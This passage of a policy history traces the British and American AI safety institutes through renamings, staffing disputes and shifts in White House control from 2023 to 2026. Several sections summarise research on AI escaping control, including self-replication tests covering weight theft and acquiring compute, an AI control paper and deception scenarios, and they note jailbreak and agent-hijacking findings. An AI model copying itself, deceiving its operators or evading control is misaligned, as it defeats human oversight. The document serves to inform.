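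Kyle dropped the everyday risks in that range and kept the extreme ones. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small existing scheme. The institute would study "the most serious risks". He added that these might one day come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and cited a report led by Yoshua Bengio. He was describing loss of control, although he did not use the term.

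The British renaming gave very little to the critics of 2023, who had wanted more attention to discrimination and surveillance. The government instead moved responsibility for discrimination to another part of the department and brought the institute closer to the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The AI Now Institute objected to that partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and could endanger national security if the state used them.

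Five days before the US institute's new name was announced, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had settled on a name that kept the word "safety". A source who had seen a draft press release said the duties were largely the same as before. Nobody has publicly explained why the name changed again that week. The final statement uses "safety" only as part of the old name.

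Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but the institute's standards had always been voluntary. Like the institute, the new centre would test models under voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance and work with other agencies on national security. But while Kelly's institute had cooperated with safety bodies abroad, the centre was to protect American companies from foreign regulators.

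Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the institute would focus more on the commercial potential of AI and continue safety testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had defended the institute in February, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

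The list of duties supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's view on testing and Carvao's on most other points. The group had lobbied to save the institute and also had reason to present the result as a success, because the centre would need support in Congress.

### Why the names changed

The change of government explains much of what happened to the American institute. Trump had revoked the order behind much of its work, its director had come from Biden's White House, and Lutnick presented the new name as a break with the previous administration. But Lutnick had no quarrel with the scientists. Meyer reported that at his confirmation hearing Lutnick had praised NIST's knowledge of AI and said he wanted the world to follow American standards, which helps to explain why he kept the institute under a new name.

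The change of government explains the renaming less well in Britain than in the United States. Labour won power in July 2024 but kept the institute's name for seven months. Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed, stayed on as chair. The taskforce had put national security first in 2023, and a Conservative minister had already promised to talk less about risk. Kyle was mostly continuing a shift that the previous government had begun.

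The timing suggests that the British announcement may have been a message to the US government, but no document confirms this. At the Paris AI summit that week, Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and both the US and the UK declined to sign the declaration. Kyle made the announcement a few days later in Munich, where Vance was accusing European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech. Freedom of speech had hardly featured in British arguments about the institute, so it is odd that Kyle's department felt the need to rule it out. Kyle's own explanation to Onwurah was that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body.

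Companies benefited from both changes, but that doesn't show that they sought them. On the day of the British renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, but it concerned the use of AI in public services and came from a different unit. In the US, the centre became the industry's main point of contact with the government, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had all signed up to help the old institute, and Americans for Responsible Innovation counted industry groups among that institute's supporters. No public evidence shows that any of them asked for a new name.

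Elon Musk's efficiency team was driving the cuts that nearly emptied the institute, and his companies xAI and Tesla had not signed up to work with it. But the team was cutting probationary staff across the government, so the cuts could have affected the institute without any hostility toward AI testers.

Almost nothing connects the staffing disputes of 2023 and 2024 with either renaming. The closest link is Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which would have pleased any NIST scientist who disliked a focus on hypothetical ones, but also investors, defence officials and anyone else who thought the Biden administration had worried too much. If the disputes had caused the renamings, the obvious step would have been to remove the people whose appointments had started them.

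### Christiano under the new administration

Paul Christiano, the researcher at the centre of the 2024 dispute, did not leave in 2025. A copy of his NIST staff page from that November, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, still listed him as head of AI safety, though it also used the institute's old name and may have been out of date. Two sources from 2026 are better evidence that he stayed. In *Paul Christiano*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, he described himself as a technical adviser at the centre. In September, the OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior technical adviser there, with government experience "spanning two administrations". At some point he had moved from running the safety work to advising on it, but the date and reason are not public.

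He had not changed his mind about AI either. In August 2026 he returned as executive director to the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he had founded. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) explains that he wanted to pursue its research, which tries to work out mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, and that he would still spend some time advising governments. He put the chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before it is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%, which he said was similar to his overall estimate for an AI takeover. His estimate in 2023 had been 22%. He was one of the best-known people journalists had called "doomers", and he had worked for more than a year for a government whose officials mocked them.

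He then raised a more conventional conflict of interest by joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it. The US criminal law on officials' financial interests also covers organisations whose boards they sit on. The foundation said he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

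The wider recusal makes sense, because a bad result for a rival's model could make OpenAI more valuable. It also meant that an expert the government had hired to test frontier models could no longer advise on testing any of them, a greater restriction on his work than any that the complaints about his EA ties had caused.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the argument about EA money furthest. In November 2025 he claimed on X that a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the claim for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* and asked the other side to respond.

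Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that wanted strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors with links to effective altruism: Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency. Together they had given more than $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest funder. She called the movement top-down rather than grassroots.

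An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that much of the foundation's work rested on the belief that science and technology had greatly improved people's lives. The spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential and also posed "some unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. The administration had some reason to see the donor as partisan, because Moskovitz had pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016, though the grants themselves may have been nonpartisan.

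Weiss-Blatt's claim about the money is believable, because the field was already known to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy. Sacks treated the whole billion dollars she counted as "propaganda money", but that total covers efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, and her map includes university laboratories.

As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap can't show what caused it, because the two countries also differ in how their press works, how fast their economies have grown and how freely people criticise official priorities. A better test would be whether American opinion soured after the grants began, and whether it did so over the dangers the grantees talk about.

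Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that it had not. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the risks that worry the billionaires. He was defending his own movement, but headlines about existential risk had a small effect in the Zurich experiments, which gives his view some support.

Adelstein also said that some wealthy people agreeing with a warning "isn't an argument against it". That is true of the warning itself, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's concern that a few donors can decide how often the public hears it. Sacks had interests too, through his close ties to technology investors, who generally gain from light regulation. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

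The Citizens had at least traced grants to named members of a public body in 2023. Sacks's claim was much broader, covering a whole country's opinions, and the post Roytburg reported was not about the US centre or its staff.

### The Georgetown documents

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner came closer to identifying a chain of influence. It had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents about Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny then held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and later became chief executive of RAND.

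According to the documents, Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET staff member, to help develop the administration's AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits. While Buchanan was in the White House, Georgetown, which had a large Open Philanthropy grant, went on paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university for the cost each month.

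The rest of the chain comes from other reporting. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

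The Examiner opened its story with staff who "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic", which implies that the company got what its investor had paid for. The timing makes that hard to believe. Anthropic was only a few months old when Buchanan joined the White House, and it released no product until 2023. Its letter supporting export controls came more than two years after the US first imposed them. Many defence officials and members of Congress with no ties to Moskovitz also supported restricting China's access to chips.

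The newspaper itself raised the main objection, which was that the ties did not mean CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy had no need to instruct Buchanan, because it had already funded CSET, the think tank where the White House looked for experts.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit from it personally, but the charity, which funds AI policy work, now had a large holding in an AI company.

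None of this concerned the safety institute, where neither man worked. Sacks had left his White House post in March without a named replacement, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, but suspicion of Anthropic continued. In the same month as the Examiner's story, the administration pushed out the US centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the company.

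## The removal of Collin Burns and White House control of the US centre, 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns was director of the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for less than a week. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Unnamed sources told the Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department, however, told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it had decided on somebody else while Burns was still joining.

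### Two accounts of the same week

The Daily Signal published first, on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration, while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change. Mitchell originally wrote that Burns would leave the centre but later withdrew the statement. The withdrawal fits the department's position that Burns had never properly started.

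The Post's story appeared a day later. According to Hansen's summary in MeriTalk, a government technology news site, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

These versions conflict less than they seem to. Burns could have been four days into the job and still onboarding, and the department could have chosen a new director because the White House wanted one. The department's statement to Mitchell did not mention the White House or Anthropic, so it doesn't contradict the Post on who made the decision or why.

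The department almost certainly knew where Burns had worked. His LinkedIn profile showed him at Anthropic from December 2024, and his experience there was presumably part of his appeal. If the White House learned of it only after he was chosen, as the Post's account implies, either the department had not cleared him with the president's staff or nobody on that staff had looked him up.

Most later coverage follows the Post. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* stated as fact that the administration had removed Burns over his ties to Anthropic, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* attributed the same explanation to earlier reports. Neither independently confirms the Post's account. Transformer wrote that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason, without giving the rest. Even so, the Post's account is more convincing because, unlike the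 department's, it explains why the department would drop its own choice within days.

### The administration's quarrel with Anthropic

Early in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the military's use of the company's models in classified work, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court.

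Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Mitchell, citing Axios, noted that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. But when Burns was chosen, the administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, where he had worked for the previous 16 months, and his new job included testing the company's models.

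An administration could reasonably hesitate over such an appointment. The one-year rule on former employers would have applied to Burns, as would the stricter rule on shares if he still held any in Anthropic. A director who could not discuss Anthropic's models would have been at a serious disadvantage in 2026. But the department did not make this argument in public, and neither Mitchell nor Hansen reported whether Burns owned shares or had agreed to recuse himself from anything. No one seems to have objected to his earlier work at OpenAI, whose models the centre also tested.

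The published explanations of Burns's removal concern his employer and do not mention effective altruism. Early investors in Anthropic included prominent EA donors, and David Sacks had spent months attacking the movement's funders. Officials who agreed with Sacks may have disliked Anthropic partly because of those investors, but no good source reports this. Paul Christiano's position is evidence against it, because the administration kept him at the centre even though his EA ties were far better known than any Burns had.

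### Burns and Christiano compared

| | Paul Christiano, 2024 | Collin Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | NIST staff, according to unnamed sources | The White House, according to unnamed sources |
| Kind of tie | Belief in and association with EA and longtermism | Recent employment at Anthropic |
| Means | Reported threats to resign | A request that he resign, or a department decision to pick someone else |
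| Result | The department confirmed his appointment the next month | He lost the post within days, and Fall replaced him |

Christiano's critics worked below the people who were appointing him. They could threaten to leave or talk to a journalist, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo could ignore them. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, could not so easily ignore the White House's objection to Burns. The more senior side got its way in both cases, so it is hard to tell how much the nature of each man's ties mattered.

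The objections to Christiano and Burns also differed. NIST staff reportedly feared that Christiano's beliefs would distort the institute's science. That concern was about how he would do the job, and his colleagues could have tested it by checking his methods and results. Nobody has reported a similar fear about Burns's research. According to the Post, the complaint was that he came from a company the administration was fighting.

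The objection to Burns was the more conventional of the two, since ethics rules cover past employment. But those rules restrict what an official may work on and don't normally bar him from the job. The administration went well beyond them by removing Burns, and other researchers at Anthropic could conclude that it wasn't worth applying to the centre. Few experienced candidates were available, so losing applicants from one company would make hiring harder.

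Fall was an experienced manager of government science. According to Hansen, he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* also lists a doctorate in neuroscience and more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. His published career history includes no post at a company that builds frontier models.

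### The halt to published evaluations

In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website describing the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, Transformer reported. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme under which companies could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release.

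The order assigned much of the new work to other agencies. It directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models could do in cyberattacks, according to a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026). The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

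A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that criminals or others might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work the centre was already doing.

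Secrecy makes sense for some test results, such as a detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system, which could help attackers. But that risk doesn't justify withholding an overall score or a description of the method, and the case for secrecy is weaker still for models that anyone can download and test.

Chinese models often fall into this last group, and were the subject of Budd's letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd pointed out that the centre's published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the two officials to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He based his case on competition with China and support for American researchers, and accepted that the National Security Agency should have a leading part in testing.

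Despite the pause, in July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna (2026), they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. Khanna made a narrower complaint than Budd. He said the centre had stopped publishing results on how far Chinese models repeated propaganda or censored their answers, although Trump had told it to study this in his 2025 AI plan.

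### A dispute the centre did not settle

On 12 June, while the pause was in force, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way of checking users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

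The centre existed to answer this kind of question. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before the order, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the department to restore access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles, who was not usually involved in AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

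Anthropic then said, in a statement quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, that researchers at the centre had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may well be true, but the centre had been told not to publish, so people outside had to rely on Anthropic's summary of tests of its own product.

Journalists disagreed about how much influence the centre had lost. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, wrote that the White House had made the centre's work one of the main ways of deciding which models represented a leap in ability. NDTV reported that the centre had been sidelined, and that the administration had left it off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a July programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be right, since Johnson was mainly describing testing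 and NDTV was mainly describing decisions. The centre supplied technical findings that officials were free to disregard.

### Fall leaves and Congress asks why

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The department confirmed his departure but gave no reason. It said Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run the centre for the time being. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had formally started as director three weeks earlier. The Senate confirmed him on 18 May and he took the oath on 30 June, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

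A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. The department had mentioned neither in its April statement, which called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. If the official was right, the department had replaced Burns with a stopgap, which would fit a sudden order to remove him better than a considered decision that Fall was the stronger candidate. But an official might also say this after an embarrassing resignation even if it were untrue.

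Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the administration had removed Burns and Fall, deleted the testing agreements from the website and blocked the centre's reports. He said public reporting indicated that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, but the reporting on Fall describes a resignation, and no public evidence shows that anyone forced it.

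The five senators had written ten days earlier to Lutnick and five other senior officials. They asked which agencies judged a model's risk and which officials could restrict it, and they named the centre as one of several bodies whose role was unclear. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing and how a company could challenge a decision, but they did not ask about Burns. They thought the existing process was so unpredictable that it could push customers towards Chinese models.

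In a 2023 letter, members of the House Science Committee had asked whether AI safety research was good enough for NIST to fund. In 2026 members of Congress asked why the government was ignoring or hiding the work of NIST's own testers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the letter, was trying to make the centre permanent in law.

### The move towards the White House

By autumn the centre had its third name, CAISSI. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

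On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. The Information did not name the three officials, so it is not known whether Christiano was one of them.

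A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would date the invitation to around mid-April, the month Burns lost the job. The two accounts of his removal are easier to reconcile if White House officials were already helping to run the centre, or were about to, when the department changed its mind. Cairncross may also have been one of the centre's managers when he told it to stop publishing in June. The order of events in April is still unknown, and a Commerce official had some reason to present the White House's takeover as Lutnick's idea.

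The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, describes a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, said the White House had recently asked people at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The story does not name the office or mention a transfer of three officials, so the October plan may have taken a milder form, or the two reports may describe different stages of it.

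The centre still had no permanent head in November, more than three months after the department said it expected to name one in the coming weeks. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

### Independence and influence

Critics told the Associated Press that the executive branch might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or withhold findings that embarrassed the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thought the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy. He thought this sidelined consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and meant that decisions with major consequences for the public went unexplained.

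The centre was never fully independent, because it belongs to an agency within a cabinet department, and a commerce secretary could always have replaced its director or delayed a report. Its protection from political interference came mostly from NIST's habits, such as publishing methods and leaving technical judgements to career scientists. That protection is weaker when the centre's senior staff answer to the president's advisers, even if nobody tells them to change a result. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, whose colleague had defended NIST's methods during the dispute over Christiano, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

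Supporters of the new arrangement think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to June, when the centre had tested Anthropic's model but the important arguments took place elsewhere. Officials who work alongside Kratsios and Cairncross would have a better chance of being heard before a decision is made. Kratsios also told a House hearing in July that the centre would benefit from more resources.

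The funding part of that argument is weaker, because Congress controls the money. A bill drafted by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, but they had not introduced it when Transformer described it in July. A clause overriding state AI laws had already put off most Democrats. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bill that the House Science Committee considered in June, would authorise only $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The White House could ask for more in the president's budget, which would be a good test of whether it wants a stronger centre.

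The second bill would also write the centre into law and order a study of whether it should leave NIST, either to join another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. Committee members had also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War. Some people who want a stronger centre therefore also think it should not be part of NIST, and leaving NIST would not have to mean moving into the White House. A legal mandate would make it harder for any administration to sideline the centre, but would not by itself stop officials from choosing the director or holding back reports.

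The British institute shows that a testing body can work closely with a head of government and still be useful to outsiders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The US centre may have found problems that the companies did not credit to it, but readers cannot tell.

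Whether the centre publishes its research therefore matters more than which office its staff report to, and the evidence on publication so far favours the critics. One of the two officials named in the October plan had helped to impose the pause, and five months later the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That was not entirely true in July, when the Kimi K3 assessment appeared, but nobody had announced an end to the pause. The hoped-for extra influence and money had not yet arrived.

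The arrangement may also depend heavily on who holds the White House jobs. After the Associated Press's report, Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the national cyber director's office, which Cairncross had led. JNS's *Pentagon’s Kirsten Davies to lead White House cyber office* quotes her on the need to modernise and to train cyber specialists, but not on whether she would oversee the centre or let it publish.

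## What the institutes said about AGI before and after the disputes

The disputes over effective altruism do not seem to have made the British institute wary of discussing AGI. It wrote more about loss of control after 2023 than before, and by December 2025 it thought AGI could plausibly arrive within years. The American institute said little about AGI at any time. Its publications changed most after Trump returned to office, and in autumn 2026 he ordered every agency, including the institute, to call all AI "super intelligence".

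### British language in autumn 2023

In April 2023, two months before the government appointed him chair of the taskforce, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* that urged companies to slow their race to build AGI. He thought "AGI" was too bland a name for such a machine and called it "God-like AI".

By September he was using neither phrase in official writing. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, he wrote mainly about cyber and biological threats. He came closest to his essay's subject when he described the partnership with ARC Evals, which had tested whether models were capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation". The two teams planned to look at "risks just beyond the frontier".

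The Citizens published its dossier on EA ties a month later, so the dossier can't have caused this change. A likelier cause is Hogarth's new job, in which he was writing for ministers and civil servants and had to promise tests that a small team could run.

In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI sometimes called "super intelligence". He added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it yet.

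Two government papers from the same week treated the subject more carefully. The science department's discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI divided the dangers into harm to society, misuse and loss of control. It described two ways of losing control. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems because it was profitable, or a future system might try to escape control through manipulation, hacking or copying itself. The paper noted that experts dispute the second possibility. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, from the Government Office for Science, addressed existential risk by name. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from a badly controlled future system, but reported that many experts thought this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen.

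The countries at Bletchley agreed on milder wording. Their declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm and unintended problems of control, but didn't mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction. In a commentary for CSIS, Michael Frank categorized this part of the talks as "rogue AI" and superalignment, OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling systems much more intelligent than people.

On the summit's second day, the government said its new institute would test AI systems for abilities that could help someone do harm, effects on society, security, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, testers would look at whether a system could deceive its human operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help build more powerful AI. The Citizens had already accused the taskforce of being full of effective altruists, and that same week more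 than 100 organisations and individuals complained about the summit's focus on speculative risks.

### What the British institute went on to test

In May 2024 the institute published its first substantial results, from tests of five language models identified only by colour. Two of them could finish short tasks on their own, such as simple software problems, but none could plan and carry out a longer series of steps. A model that can't do this is unlikely to escape human control, so the result was reassuring.

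The institute also staffed the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition discussed AGI by name and reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report was a convenient place to discuss AGI because governments could support it without adopting the views in it.

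In February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed the institute and removed bias from its work, but the government did not announce a similar cut to its work on AI escaping human control. Two months later, institute researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping that copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The researchers concluded that current models were not a credible threat but were improving quickly.

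That same month, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving of the institute co-wrote a paper whose title included the phrase "a trajectory from today to superintelligence". It dealt with AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. The paper described five hypothetical models, each more dangerous than the last, and set out what a developer would have to prove about its safeguards for each. It concluded that nobody could yet make a convincing case of this kind for a superintelligent system. Another co-author, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit with EA funding that was one of the taskforce's original partners. Irving was the institute's chief scientist, so its leadership evidently did not object to the term "superintelligence" or to working with Redwood.

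The UK institute's May 2025 research agenda listed autonomous systems among the risks to study, alongside cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. It also included research on control and alignment. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers.

The institute made its strongest statement about AGI in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing. Models already rivalled or beat human experts in several fields, so the institute thought the trend could plausibly lead in the coming years to what people often call AGI. It also reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it ran the tests in simplified conditions and thought models would be unlikely to succeed in the real world.

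The statement about AGI was a forecast that relied partly on measurements. Results in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology can show that a model beats experts at particular tasks, but not when it will match people at most cognitive work, because nobody has a representative sample of that work to test. Even so, a government body was now endorsing an idea that the taskforce had left out of its first report, and its staff had better evidence for it than Hogarth had in 2023.

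### American documents before and after Christiano

NIST was using fairly strong language about AI risk before anyone there had reason to argue about EA. Its January 2023 risk framework advised organisations to stop developing or deploying an AI system if it presented catastrophic risks, but did not link those risks to AGI. Before the latest renaming, NIST's main AI page listed the qualities of a trustworthy system as reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. People can check these qualities in a system already in use, and the list does not mention human-level ability.

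President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the agency a reason to look further, because it defined the most worrying models by three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation. The American legal mandate therefore included loss of control, though only within a definition.

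The US institute published its strategic vision in May 2024, a month after the department confirmed Paul Christiano's appointment. The document set out three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting other institutions working on the subject. It focused on risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In July the institute published draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, followed in January 2025 by a second draft with more detail on cyber, chemical and biological risks. The guidance covers deliberate misuse by people, so it leaves out harm that a model might cause by evading its operators.

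The American institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, before or around their release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. In the American team's tests, Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public security challenges and o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The American institute came closest to the AGI debate in the tests of AI development. A model that could do AI research might help to build its successors, and people who worry about AGI often expect that to make progress too fast to control. The institute reported the scores without drawing that conclusion.

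Its later work turned to attackers and foreign rivals. One publication on NIST's list dealt with outsiders hijacking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, by hiding instructions in the material they read. In its June 2025 statement on the renaming, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. People also fear covert behaviour from a system that escapes control, but here the suspected source is a foreign government.

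The centre's best-known publication under its second name was a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These findings are useful to a company choosing a model but have no bearing on AGI.

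In March 2026, a month before Collin Burns lost the directorship, the centre's chief of staff presented its priorities to NIST's outside advisers. According to NIST (2026), there were five:

- spreading the use of AI through the economy
- making the international environment favourable to American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting secure deployment
- protecting American AI from adversaries

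A testing body could fit an assessment of loss of control into the fourth of these, but none of the five requires one.

The table sets the main documents from both countries side by side.

| Date | Document | Most extreme danger covered | What officials measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | UK: taskforce's first progress report | Self-replication; no AGI, superintelligence or existential risk | Nothing yet |
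| Oct 2023 | UK: discussion paper on capabilities and risks | Loss of control, which it calls contested | Nothing; reviewed research |
| Oct 2023 | UK: *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | Existential threat, which it doesn't rule out | Nothing; wrote scenarios |
| Nov 2023 | 28 countries: Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm and problems of control; no AGI or extinction | Nothing |
| Nov 2023 | UK: paper introducing the institute | Loss of control, one of four areas for testing | Nothing yet |
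| May 2024 | UK: first test results | Models acting on their own | Chemistry, biology, cyber, agents, safeguards |
| May 2024 | US: strategic vision | Harm to national security, public safety and rights | Nothing yet |
| July 2024 and Jan 2025 | US: misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | Deliberate misuse, such as for weapons | Nothing; advised developers |
| Nov and Dec 2024 | US and UK: joint tests | Dangerous abilities in biology, cyber and AI development | Scores on tasks in each area |
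| May 2025 | UK: research agenda | Loss of control of autonomous systems | Nothing; set priorities |
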